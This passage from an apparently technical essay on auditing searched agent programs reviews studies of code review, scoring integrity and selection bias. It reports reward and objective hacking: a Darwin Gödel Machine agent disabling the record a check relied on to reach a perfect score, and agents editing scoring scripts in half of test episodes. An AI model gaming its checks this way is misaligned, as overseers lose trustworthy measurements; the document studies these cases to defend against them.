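Having the code is not enough, partly because code is hard to read and even experts miss faults in it. Publishing a program also doesn't prove that its operator used it for a particular decision, or used it honestly. Kroll and his co-authors discuss the United States diversity visa lottery, in which a computer picks applicants at random. An official could publish a fair lottery program, run it repeatedly until a friend won, and announce only the last result, and nobody could detect this from the code.

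Both problems affect searched skeletons. A search archive may contain dozens of similar programs, so a claimant who receives one needs evidence that it handled her claim. The text the executor model generates also depends partly on chance each time. An insurer that disliked an answer could run the same skeleton again, and the code would look the same.

Cryptography can sometimes replace disclosure. Before making any decisions, an operator can publish a *commitment* to its program, which keeps the program secret but lets others detect any later change to it. It can later give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A claimant could then check that the insurer had applied the same committed rules to her as to everyone else, even if the insurer kept its fraud checks secret. For a skeleton, the commitment would have to cover the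 executor model and the records of its replies as well as the Python. Somebody would also have to choose which property to prove, and the safety reviewer shows that this choice can go badly wrong.

### The controller that called no model

The best evidence that readable code helps an auditor comes from ALFWorld, a game in which the player reads descriptions of rooms in a house and gives text commands to do chores, such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Lee and colleagues' search method to build skeletons for the game while testing a way to trace where measured gains come from. The meta agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the executor model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is tiny by current standards.

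The original skeleton had 66 lines, excluding blank lines and comments, and completed none of the 50 games in the search set. The search expanded it to 503 lines, and it completed all 50. It also completed 93.3% of 120 held-out games, even though these included kinds of chore and a type of room absent from the search set. These figures alone would give good reason to think the search had found a way to make a very weak model competent.

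The code contains a table of 47 kinds of object and the places where each is likely to be. It uses fixed text patterns to pick out the object and the destination from the description of the chore. Other rules match cooling to the fridge, heating to the microwave and cleaning to the sink. One routine chooses the next command from those the game allows, and another breaks the loop if the program starts to repeat itself. Nothing in the 503 lines calls the executor model, Qwen, so it had no part in any of the 50 wins.

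An auditor can quickly check that the code never calls the model by searching the file for the function that makes the call. Python also allows indirect calls, for instance by building a function's name while the program runs, so the auditor has to rule those out as well. The finding then passes the test because the model never returns anything, and replacing Qwen with the best available model would not change the score.

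Reading the code can also prevent a misreading of the game records. In one excerpt that Ding and colleagues print, the skeleton returns each command with a field called `thought`, which it fills with the name of the current phase of its plan. Someone who read only the records could easily mistake this for the model's reasoning. A second excerpt for the same executor comes from different code, which has a different list of places to look for a tomato. Neither excerpt calls a model, but an auditor would want to know which version achieved the score.

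Testing on the held-out games did not expose the controller because those games use the same objects, appliances and rules as the search set. Ding and colleagues suggest that the meta agent's model may also have known ALFWorld from its training, which would explain how the rules covered chores that never came up during the search. The search for a slightly larger executor, Qwen3.5-2B, also produced a program that called no model. With still larger executors, the skeletons put similar knowledge into prompts, templates and rules. An auditor can find that knowledge by reading the code, but can't tell how much the model relies on it.

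Whether the controller is a fault depends on what it was meant to do. It is an excellent program for winning ALFWorld games cheaply, but a failure as a better way to use a small language model, and an operator who advertised it as an AI agent would mislead customers. In either case, finding it is a clear success for the auditor, because it was plainly visible in the code and even the held-out score had given no sign of it.

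### How well people review such code

The absence of a model call is about the easiest property to check. Experiments with planted faults give some idea of how well people check harder ones. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and developers to look for small faults in three Java methods. Each person had written one method alone, produced another with a language model's help, and never seen the third. They didn't know while programming that a comprehension test would follow.

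| Code under review | Faults found | Average time | Marks on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Memory accounts for some of this. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own methods, compared with 34.3% in the methods they had produced with a model. An auditor of hand-built software can ask for help from someone in the first row, but everyone who reads a searched skeleton is in the last row, including the engineer who started the search. The participants also had short methods and a description of what each one should do, so an auditor with 500 lines and no description will probably do worse.

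People are also better at approving correct code than at catching errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines that state what must be true of a function's result, generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5, and more experienced programmers did no better. Those who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123.

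The worst case involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. One assertion looked plausible but rejected the right result whenever an element occurred twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. To find the error, a reader had to think of a list with a repeated element and work through it.

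### Comments and names

Search loops often generate an explanation along with the code, as Meta Agent Search does with its descriptions. Kaufman and Murali tested how comments affect people's judgments of assertions. Some assertions had a comment that described them exactly, others had one that was wrong, too strict or too loose, and some had none. Comments gave no overall benefit, and even exact ones were not significantly better than none. Comments that left out a condition led to less accurate judgments than exact comments did, and made participants more confident than they were with no comment.

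The label "safety reviewer" is incomplete in this way because it correctly describes what the prompt asks for but leaves out that the skeleton ignores the reply.

Language models have a similar weakness. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed parts of programs without changing what they did. Models generally understood the code less well when the names were uninformative or misleading, and their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. Changing the prompts and training the models further didn't eliminate the problem. An auditor who uses a model could therefore have it read the skeleton twice, once as it stands and once with the comments removed and `SAFETY_REVIEWER` renamed to something like `PROMPT_2`. If the two reports disagree about what the code does, the model relied on the wording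 in at least one of them. Good names also carry information, so the neutral version shouldn't replace the original.

### Models as reviewers

Models already do much of the code review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, in projects that receive them from both people and AI agents. Among agent-written requests with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 57.63% and people alone 8.08%, though some people may have read the code without leaving a comment. Among human-written requests, people alone had reviewed 25.21%.

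How well these reviews work depends heavily on the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five small functions. Claude found textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too soon, in every run. A second set contained code that was wrong only by the conventions of some field. One function calculated part of a year's insurance premium by dividing by 365, where the convention required the actual number of days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model, though the exact rates mean little with so few functions. Reviewers can miss such bugs because, if they don't know the convention, they have nothing in the code to compare the calculation with. The same problem applies to the insurer's skeletons.

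Larger studies use faults from real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected changes to open-source programs that had introduced bugs people later confirmed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 47.7%, so results in this area go out of date quickly. Agents did worse when a bug depended on code elsewhere in the project, and much worse on a company's private code, where they more often needed context that the change didn't contain. They also rarely ran code, and even the best model did so in fewer than one in ten of its turns.

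A reviewer can find the right place in the code and still misunderstand the fault. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models reviewed 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong mechanism. An operator who acted on such a report might repair something harmless and think the problem was fixed, so an auditor should ask for the mechanism and try to reproduce it.

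Sensitive reviewers also raise false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of several models on 47 planted defects and 69 harmless changes to scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. The three that caught the most defects also rejected the most good code. Models may also be biased by where code comes from. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code compared with code from language models. Those models are now old, but an auditor comparing a searched skeleton with a hand-written one should check for this bias first.

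Human reviewers may still miss serious problems when a language model helps them. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The experts found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Length

Nearly all these difficulties increase with the amount of code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and scored them with F1, which here combines the share of problems found with the share of reports that were correct. The score on large changes was one-fifteenth of the score on small ones. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that the flaws that general coding agents missed tended to be in longer files. File length had little effect on specialised tools that first reduced the code to a compact map of its possible paths.

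Agents find more bugs when an audit is divided into smaller parts. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 codebases averaging 57,000 lines, which contained 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that audited a whole codebase at once found fewer than 1% of these bugs. Splitting the files into small groups, with a separate session for each, raised this share roughly tenfold, but no model found more than 20.8%. Human and model judges accepted about 85% of the agents' findings as real, but these were mostly different bugs from the ones the maintainers fixed, with more errors in arithmetic and comparisons and fewer cases where the program failed to handle some kind of input.

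A skeleton of 503 lines is far smaller than these codebases, so the percentages don't transfer. The pattern still matters for an audit, because a long list of genuine faults from a model is poor evidence that few others remain. An auditor can reduce the code that needs close reading by tracing backwards from each tool call and returned answer, as with the dozen lines, and setting aside anything that can't affect them. A search loop that can add code with no penalty for length makes every later audit harder.

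### From a suspicion to a finding

A reader who suspects a fault in code can often write a test for it that others can check. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 program changes by AI agents that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. A model broke each task description into separate requirements, compared the change with them, and wrote a test for each apparent breach. A test counted only if a known correct solution passed it and a second model judged that the task required the behaviour. By this method, 1,545 of the changes (34.4%) broke a requirement.

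The method needs a list of requirements and a correct solution to compare with. For a part of a searched skeleton, an auditor usually has neither and must write at least the requirement. For the dozen lines, the requirement could be that the skeleton never returns an answer the reviewer has called unsafe. A test can then replace the reviewer with a stub that always replies "unsafe" and run the skeleton on one claim. The skeleton still returns the answer, and anyone who doubts the auditor's reading can repeat the test without knowing Python.

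The table below applies the same approach to the questions that an auditor of a searched skeleton is likely to ask.

| Question | Does reading settle it? | Why, or what else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools can the skeleton run? | Yes | The auditor must also read the tools and rule out indirect calls |
| How many times can it call the model? | Yes, if the loops have fixed limits | The limit holds for any replies |
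| Does it call the model at all? | Yes | The ALFWorld controller never does |
| Can the reviewer's verdict change the answer? | Yes | The auditor traces the returned value backwards |
| Will it always finish? | Partly | Each call to a model or tool also needs a time limit |
| Does it contain answers or rules fitted to a benchmark? | Partly | Tables and text patterns are visible, but a fitted threshold can look like an ordinary number |
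| Does it follow the conventions of its field? | Partly | Someone has to supply the convention |
| Would a connected reviewer catch bad answers? | No, though reading can show that it lacks the information to do so | Trials with known bad answers |
| How much does a given part add to the score? | No, unless the part can't affect the output | Runs with and without the part |
| Did this version produce the disputed decision? | No | A commitment or a reliable record of the run |
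| Why is this part there? | No | Evidence about how the part arose |

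## Checking the scoring that guided the search

The insurer uses the length rule only because the skeleton containing it had the highest score, so the auditor needs to know whether that score was reliable. A corrupted test does more damage here than in hand-written software. If a programmer switches off a failing test, a fault may get through, but whatever reasons people had for the other parts of the program still hold. A search loop selects the whole skeleton by its score, so a corrupted score removes the only reason for using any part of it.

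The score must be *valid*, meaning it supports the conclusions people draw from it. It must also be *intact*, meaning the search did not improperly alter the code, data or records behind it.

Even a score that has not been tampered with may not measure what it is meant to measure. In one of the hyperagent experiments, programs predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. The first program scored zero on held-out papers, and the best program after the search scored 0.710 in the median run. Zhang and colleagues explain that the first program's answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early gain came from learning the format. A hand-designed reviewer scored 0.630 on the same papers, so it is a much better baseline than the first program.

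The archive also contains zeros for tasks that agents never attempted. To save money, the loop first tests each hyperagent on a few tasks and, if it fails, records a zero for all the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests in stages, first on 10 tasks from SWE-bench, then on 50 more, and on a total of 200 for the strongest agents. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard error is about 16 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. An auditor who compares two scores from such an archive should first check how many tasks each agent attempted.

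### Five roles and seven obligations

An auditor can examine a search's changes one by one to check whether the search left its scoring intact. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) provides a scheme for this. Its definition of tampering requires that an auditor be able to identify a breach by comparing the state before and after a change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the score went up. This suits a searched skeleton, which has no designer to question. Because "tampering" suggests a culprit, a more neutral name for an auditor's report of such a breach is an *integrity finding*.

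Each finding gets one label for the role of the affected code and another for the obligation that code breaks. Of the five roles, *execution* loads and runs a skeleton, *evaluation* turns its outputs into scores, and *selection* decides which skeletons to keep. *Recording* stores versions and results, and *propagation* supplies stored material to later rounds. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented breaches from the insurer's search.

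| Obligation | What must hold | A breach at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score supports the stated conclusion | Referring a claim to staff counts as a correct decision |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | The log gives 81% for a run that scored 74% |
| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure that governs it | The loop compares skeletons after one run, though the rules require three |
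| Authorization and access boundaries | Code stays within its permissions | A skeleton reads the staff's decisions on the claims it is deciding |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | The file of old claims differs from the approved one |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right source and version | A score listed under version 12 belongs to version 9 |
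| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | The total leaves out claims on which the skeleton crashed |

The obligations draw on older work about data and security, such as Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles for protecting information in computers, so they give the auditor a standard that doesn't come from the search. Some of them still depend on someone having set a rule. For example, if the insurer never decided how many runs a comparison needs, a comparison based on one run doesn't violate any procedure. As with invariants, the auditor should ask for these rules before looking at any changes.

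### Planted edits

Recorded changes from real searches have no labels marking the bad edits. Wang and colleagues therefore took changes from the hyperagent, Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow runs and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. In each pair, one edit breaks a chosen obligation, while the other is in the same place and seems to serve the same purpose but breaks nothing. Since Sol wrote both, an auditor can't identify the bad edits just by recognising its style. People checked the quality of a subset.

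In the *classification* task (1,765 samples), the auditor judges whether the particular lines it is given break an obligation. In the *localization* task (1,801 samples), it must find the bad lines in the whole change, which is closer to a real audit. The table gives results for some of the auditors, and all columns of figures after the first are for localization.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Bad edits found | Benign edits flagged | Obligation named correctly | Cost of localization |
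|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 55.2% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 61.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 46.0% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 59.2% | $3.50 |
| Random baseline | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | none |

The small Qwen model found nearly as many bad edits as Opus 5, but it also flagged four in five of the benign edits. So if an operator reports that its auditor finds 83% of bad edits, readers can learn very little from that figure unless they also know how often the auditor flags benign edits.

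Naming the broken obligation was much harder than spotting a bad edit. Even in the classification task, where the auditor knows which lines to judge, no model named the right obligation for more than 52.3% of the bad edits. The localization figures understate how well the models name obligations, because an edit that the auditor misses also counts as wrongly named. Dividing 61.3 by 86.7 suggests that Sol named the right obligation for about 70% of the bad edits it found. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of judgment. A score stored under the wrong version has the wrong source, but the record also fails to match what happened, so two careful people might choose different labels. The label matters because the operator has to know which rule the code broke to repair it.

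These tests probably make the auditors look slightly better than they are. Every planted bad edit breaks an obligation by design, while real changes include arguable cases. Sol also wrote the edits that it and its sister models later judged, though Opus 5, from a different company, did about as well. The false-flag rates could be too high, because the planted benign edits are in sensitive places where an auditor is likely to be suspicious, while many ordinary edits have nothing to do with scoring. They could also be too low, because real changes may contain odd but harmless code that Sol would not have thought of.

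### The released runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to audit published runs. These included runs of Meta Agent Search, which they call ADAS, and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't redesign its own skeleton. The false-flag calculation below explains the table's last column, which is not theirs.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Benign edits per iteration that would give the same rate |
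|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search (ADAS) | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

They also traced the ancestry of each run's final best agent and counted the findings that were still active in it. The averages were 5.2 for hyperagents, 3.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.3 for AFlow. In the hyperagent and Darwin Gödel Machine runs, some findings from the first ten iterations remained after the full 80 to 100 iterations. Meta Agent Search has no figure because its released files don't record which skeleton came from which.

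If all these findings are correct, most steps in three well-known searches broke an obligation, and the winning agents had inherited several breaches. But the rates count everything Luna flagged, and Wang and colleagues inspected only a sample of its findings on real changes by hand. The whole audit produced 774 findings, few enough for a small team to check them all.

### How many flags could be false

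Luna flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. Suppose a change contains $n$ benign edits and nothing else, and that Luna makes its mistakes independently. The chance of at least one false flag is then

$$P(\text{at least one false flag}) = 1 - (1 - 0.063)^n$$

For ten edits this comes to about 48%, so a clean change of moderate size would receive an integrity finding nearly half the time. The last column of the table above inverts the formula to give the number of benign edits at which false flags alone would produce the observed rate. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that number is 15. Its agents rewrite whole tools, often in several files, so 15 separate edits in one iteration would not be unusual.

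The calculation doesn't show that the findings are false. Luna's mistakes may come in clusters, for instance when it misunderstands the purpose of a change and flags five of its lines. That would lower the chance that a given clean change receives any flag. The share of iterations with at least one flag provides a rough check. Meta Agent Search averaged 1.12 flags per iteration. If these were independent errors at a rate of 6.3%, no more than about 69% of its iterations should have had at least one, but 84.6% did. Hyperagents also exceeded its limit (73.6% against about 62%), while the Darwin Gödel Machine was below its limit of 70%. Random errors alone therefore don't explain the results for the first two systems. Their programs may share some feature that Luna flags, rightly or wrongly, or Luna may tend to return one finding whenever someone asks it to look for problems.

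The share of false flags also depends on how common bad edits are. If one edit in 50 were bad, Luna would flag about 15 of the 20 bad edits in a set of 1,000 and about 62 of the 980 benign ones, so about four in five flags would be false. If half the edits were bad, about 92% of the flags would be correct.

How long flagged code persists doesn't help separate true findings from false ones. Harmless code that Luna wrongly flags can survive 80 iterations as easily as a real breach, because the loop does not select against either. An absence of findings is also weak evidence that a change is safe. If a change contains three bad edits and Luna has about a 25% chance of missing each one independently, it will miss at least one about 58% of the time.

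An auditor who wants to claim that searched skeletons are less trustworthy than hand-built ones needs a comparison with human-written code. Wang and colleagues audited five automated systems but no changes by ordinary programmers. If Luna also reported a finding in 70% of the commits to a well-run project, we could conclude little about automated search from the rate for hyperagents. If it reported one in 10%, the difference would need an explanation. The comparison would cost only a few dollars in model fees.

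### What a finding can mean

Meta Agent Search has the highest rate, though it seems to have the least opportunity to interfere with its scoring. Its meta agent writes only one function, and code from Hu and colleagues scores that function's answers. Python code running in the same process as a scorer can sometimes reach outside its function, so an auditor should check that it didn't, but the design gives no reason to expect this in more than four out of five iterations.

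The most common role among these findings was execution, at 42%, and the most common obligation was procedural integrity, at 41%. These shares are rough because Luna often chose the wrong label for planted edits. Nobody specified which procedure the function was supposed to follow. The description that the meta agent generated could serve as one, and a function that skips a step in its description arguably breaks a procedure. But that description doesn't record a designer's intent, so a finding of this kind depends on the same missing intent that the scheme was meant to avoid relying on.

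Names cause a similar problem. Two of the best skeletons from the mathematics search are named "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop". "Multimodal" normally means a system handles images or sound as well as text, but these skeletons answered text questions, and Hu and colleagues list support for images as future work. A strict auditor could call the names false records, but correcting them would not change any score.

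Luna's findings are consistent with the "thorough manual inspections" that Hu and colleagues report. They were worried about code that might act destructively, and a function that leaves out one reviewer's vote isn't destructive. Luna's findings therefore don't show that they overlooked anything dangerous.

With hyperagents, 59% of the findings concern evaluation, although the search could not change the official scoring. Wang and colleagues assign roles by what the code does, wherever it is, so these findings can involve code outside the official scoring. Hyperagents wrote their own performance trackers and kept notes on earlier versions, and a mistake in those could mislead later changes without affecting the official score. Some findings may concern the tasks themselves, which also involved evaluation because the programs judged research papers and designed reward functions for robots.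 An auditor should therefore sort evaluation findings by whether the code feeds the official score, informs later changes or only does the task.

### A perfect score after two changes

One case is much better established because the system's builders reported it themselves. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine in a side experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the executor model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes produced text that looked like a tool call and its result, although no tool had run. In one example, the made-up result was that six tests had passed.

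The loop searched for 150 iterations for an agent design that would stop inventing tool calls. It scored each candidate on three tasks, with up to one point for having no invented tool calls in the logs. A candidate with none could earn up to one more point for using real tools throughout, so the maximum was 2. One candidate reached 1.67 without cheating. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent, but it still invented tool calls. One of those changes disabled the record the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that record alone. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*.

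A rule that picks the highest score would have deployed the skeleton with the fault and discarded the one that had mostly fixed it. Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions, but it still happened in this run, where they had hidden them. The check was unaltered, but it failed because it relied on a record that the agent's own code produced.

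A code reviewer could easily have missed the edit, because a comment beside it describes what sounds like a routine change of format. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check or tidy up, but the auditor doesn't need to know, since the score was invalid either way. It is harder to say which obligation the edit broke. The instruction protected the record, the record was no longer complete, and the score no longer measured the fault, so the violation could reasonably be described in any of these three ways.

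This is one incident with an old model and three tasks, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Wang and colleagues audited only the main runs from each paper, so this incident probably isn't among their 166 findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It would make a good test for Luna or any other auditor. Zhang and colleagues write in the same paper that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, which again shows how much such a conclusion depends on the standard used.

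### Keeping the scoring out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to make the evaluation function read-only, so that no candidate can change it. An operator can also compute the official score separately, using a clean copy of the function stored where the search can't reach it. If a candidate then changes its own copy, the official score isn't affected.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested separate scoring with agents that tried to improve machine-learning programs. The scoring script was in the same folder as the code the agents could edit. The agents were instructed to improve the score, with no mention of tampering, and they changed the scoring or reporting code in half of the episodes. With separate scoring, none of these changes affected the official score, and the median run took 25% to 31% longer.

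The figure of one half comes from only three tasks and two open models, one of them very small, and it counts any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, even a harmless one. The rate was the same for both models, but each model ran equally often with two kinds of agent, so one kind may have made such edits in nearly every run and the other in almost none.

Separate scoring doesn't stop a candidate from reading the answers in advance. When it was the only defence, Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks read held-out data in every episode. When they also blocked access to that data, all 120 attacks on each model's runs failed. Agents without a script never tried to read the held-out data. To protect against both problems, an operator needs both defences.

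Neither defence would have prevented the incident with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the scorer was hidden and unaltered but received a bad record. *BenchShield* (2026) draws a wider boundary that includes every component on the path to the score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the program that runs the tools could have kept its own list of calls, outside the code that the search could edit. Similarly, if the insurer's score depends on whether a reviewer approved an answer, the insurer should get that fact from its own record of the model's replies instead of a summary that the skeleton writes.

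Logs make it possible to check all of this later. For the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues released the prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results. With such logs, an auditor can rescore the winning skeleton and its ancestors on the same tasks with a clean evaluation function, then compare the results with the archived scores. Small differences prove little, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. Atinafu and Cohen found mismatches between the reported and trusted scores in 11 of 240 episodes in which the agent had changed nothing, and they labelled these inconclusive. But if the new scores broadly agree with the old ones, the auditor can report that no edit greatly inflated the recorded results, even if many findings remain unresolved.

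The auditor must also confirm that these protections were in place for the run in question. In the hyperagent paper, Zhang and colleagues say a fixed evaluation process improves safety and stability, but they also see promise in letting hyperagents adapt that process. They already have preliminary results for a version that can change how the loop selects earlier agents to build on.

None of these safeguards would have stopped the ALFWorld controller, which won its games without altering the scorer. *BenchShield* points out that a run can stay within every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success.

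## Finding where a measured gain comes from

Suppose the insurer's scoring was sound and no edit interfered with it. The winning skeleton matched the staff's decisions on 80% of the old claims, and the hand-written skeleton that the search started from matched 60%. The insurer cites this 20-point gain as its reason for using the new skeleton. Some of the gain may be luck, because the search picked the highest of many uncertain scores. Some may come from a shortcut that works only on claims like these. Some may also come from calling the model more often, which the insurer could have done with the old skeleton. A better design can explain only the rest of the gain, which an auditor can roughly estimate.

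### Luck in picking the winner

A hypothetical search produces 25 skeletons, each of which would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. The loop scores each one on 20 questions, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 20}$, or about 11 percentage points, and the highest of 25 such scores is typically almost two standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 72% on average, which is 22 points above its true level, even though all 25 skeletons are equally accurate.

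This inflation is the *selection error*, or winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for loops that keep a change if it scores better. For the best-scoring of $K$ candidates on fresh questions, their result comes to

$$\text{expected overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.0 for four candidates and 2.0 for 25. The standard error of the part of a score that differs between candidates is $e$, and the standard deviation of their true quality is $s$. In the example above, $s$ is zero. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points instead, the winner would on average score 24 points above the typical candidate, but only 4 of those points would come from higher true accuracy.

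Independent errors are the worst case. Candidates in a real search usually answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. Suppose all 25 skeletons give the same result on 10 of the 20 questions, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering each of the other 10 correctly. The average overstatement then falls from 22 points to about 15. An even split is realistic, because the part of the error that differs between candidates made up roughly half of the error variance in Hu and Tang's runs.

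They tested the effect with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. In a study with a plan fixed in advance, covering four combinations of model and task, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the search set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a smaller experiment that started from an already good instruction, the measured gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. Both experiments edited only instructions, so the figures may not carry over to searches that rewrite code.

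Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used for selection. This cost about a tenth as much as a search with 16 questions, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still larger than a 5-point gain, and they estimate that confirming gains that small would take a few hundred questions. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

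Running the winner again on the same questions only partly solves the problem. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, with four new runs of each task after every accepted edit. The new score no longer benefits from a lucky run, but the skeleton may still happen to suit those tasks, so they also keep 72 tasks out of the search. They give a simple upper limit for luck between runs, $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $s$ is now the noise in one score. With 10 to 30 candidates and one run each, the limit was 5 to 6 points on their benchmark, and with four runs it was about half that.

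An operator may also want to know how well its way of choosing skeletons works, as distinct from how well one winner did. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the winner's curse as the gap between the two. Its method takes the search's shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in half, using one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the candidates. On mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, the winner's own score was on average 1 to 3 points higher than this method's estimate, partly because the method spreads its weight over several candidates instead of picking one. A few points can still reverse a decision. In the paper's random searches on the law questions, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in only 15 of 44 cases.

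Selection error affects hand-built skeletons too, because engineers also try several versions and keep the best. They rarely record how many they tried, but a search archive usually contains every candidate and its score, so the auditor of a searched skeleton can put the number of candidates, $K$, into the formula. If the insurer's search scored 30 candidates on 128 claims, and the true rate of matching the staff was 70% for each, luck could add about 8 points to the best score.

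### Splitting a gain into three parts

A fresh test set controls for luck, but it can't distinguish a better design from a shortcut or extra model calls. Ding and colleagues built Harness-Delta Attribution to make that distinction. It compares the starting skeleton $S_0$ and the winner $S_{\mathrm{best}}$ with two variants made without search.

For one variant, the auditor gives the starting skeleton as much computing power as the winner uses. If the winner calls the model ten times per task and the starting skeleton calls it once, the auditor might run the starting skeleton ten times and take the most common answer. Call this $S_0^{\mathrm{scaled}}$. For the other, the auditor searches the winner's code and prompts for shortcuts and disables each one with the smallest edit that will do it, leaving everything else in place. Call this $S_{\mathrm{best}}^{\mathrm{clean}}$. The gain then splits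 as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
T &= \mathrm{score}(S_0^{\mathrm{scaled}}) - \mathrm{score}(S_0) \\
O &= \mathrm{score}(S_{\mathrm{best}}) - \mathrm{score}(S_{\mathrm{best}}^{\mathrm{clean}}) \\
G &= \mathrm{score}(S_{\mathrm{best}}^{\mathrm{clean}}) - \mathrm{score}(S_0^{\mathrm{scaled}})
\end{aligned}$$

$T$ is *test-time scaling*, the gain that more computing power alone would have produced. $O$ is *overfitting*, the gain that disappears when the shortcuts are removed. The residual $G$ is the rest of the measured gain.

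Suppose the insurer's old skeleton makes one call per claim and the new one makes five. Running the old one five times and taking a vote raises its agreement with the staff from 60% to 65%. Staff added an F to the end of a claim's reference number after refusing it for suspected fraud, and the auditor finds a line in the new skeleton that refuses every claim whose number ends in F. This line can't help with new claims, because they don't have the F yet. Removing it lowers the new skeleton's agreement from 80% to 70%. So $T$ is 5 points, $O$ is 10 and $G$ is 5, and only a quarter of the reported 20-point gain could come from a better design.

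Ding and colleagues call $O$ a lower bound because it counts only shortcuts that the auditor found and could disable without damaging other code. A threshold fitted to the old claims stays in the cleaned version if the auditor overlooks it. Its contribution is then counted in $G$, so they call $G$ an upper bound.

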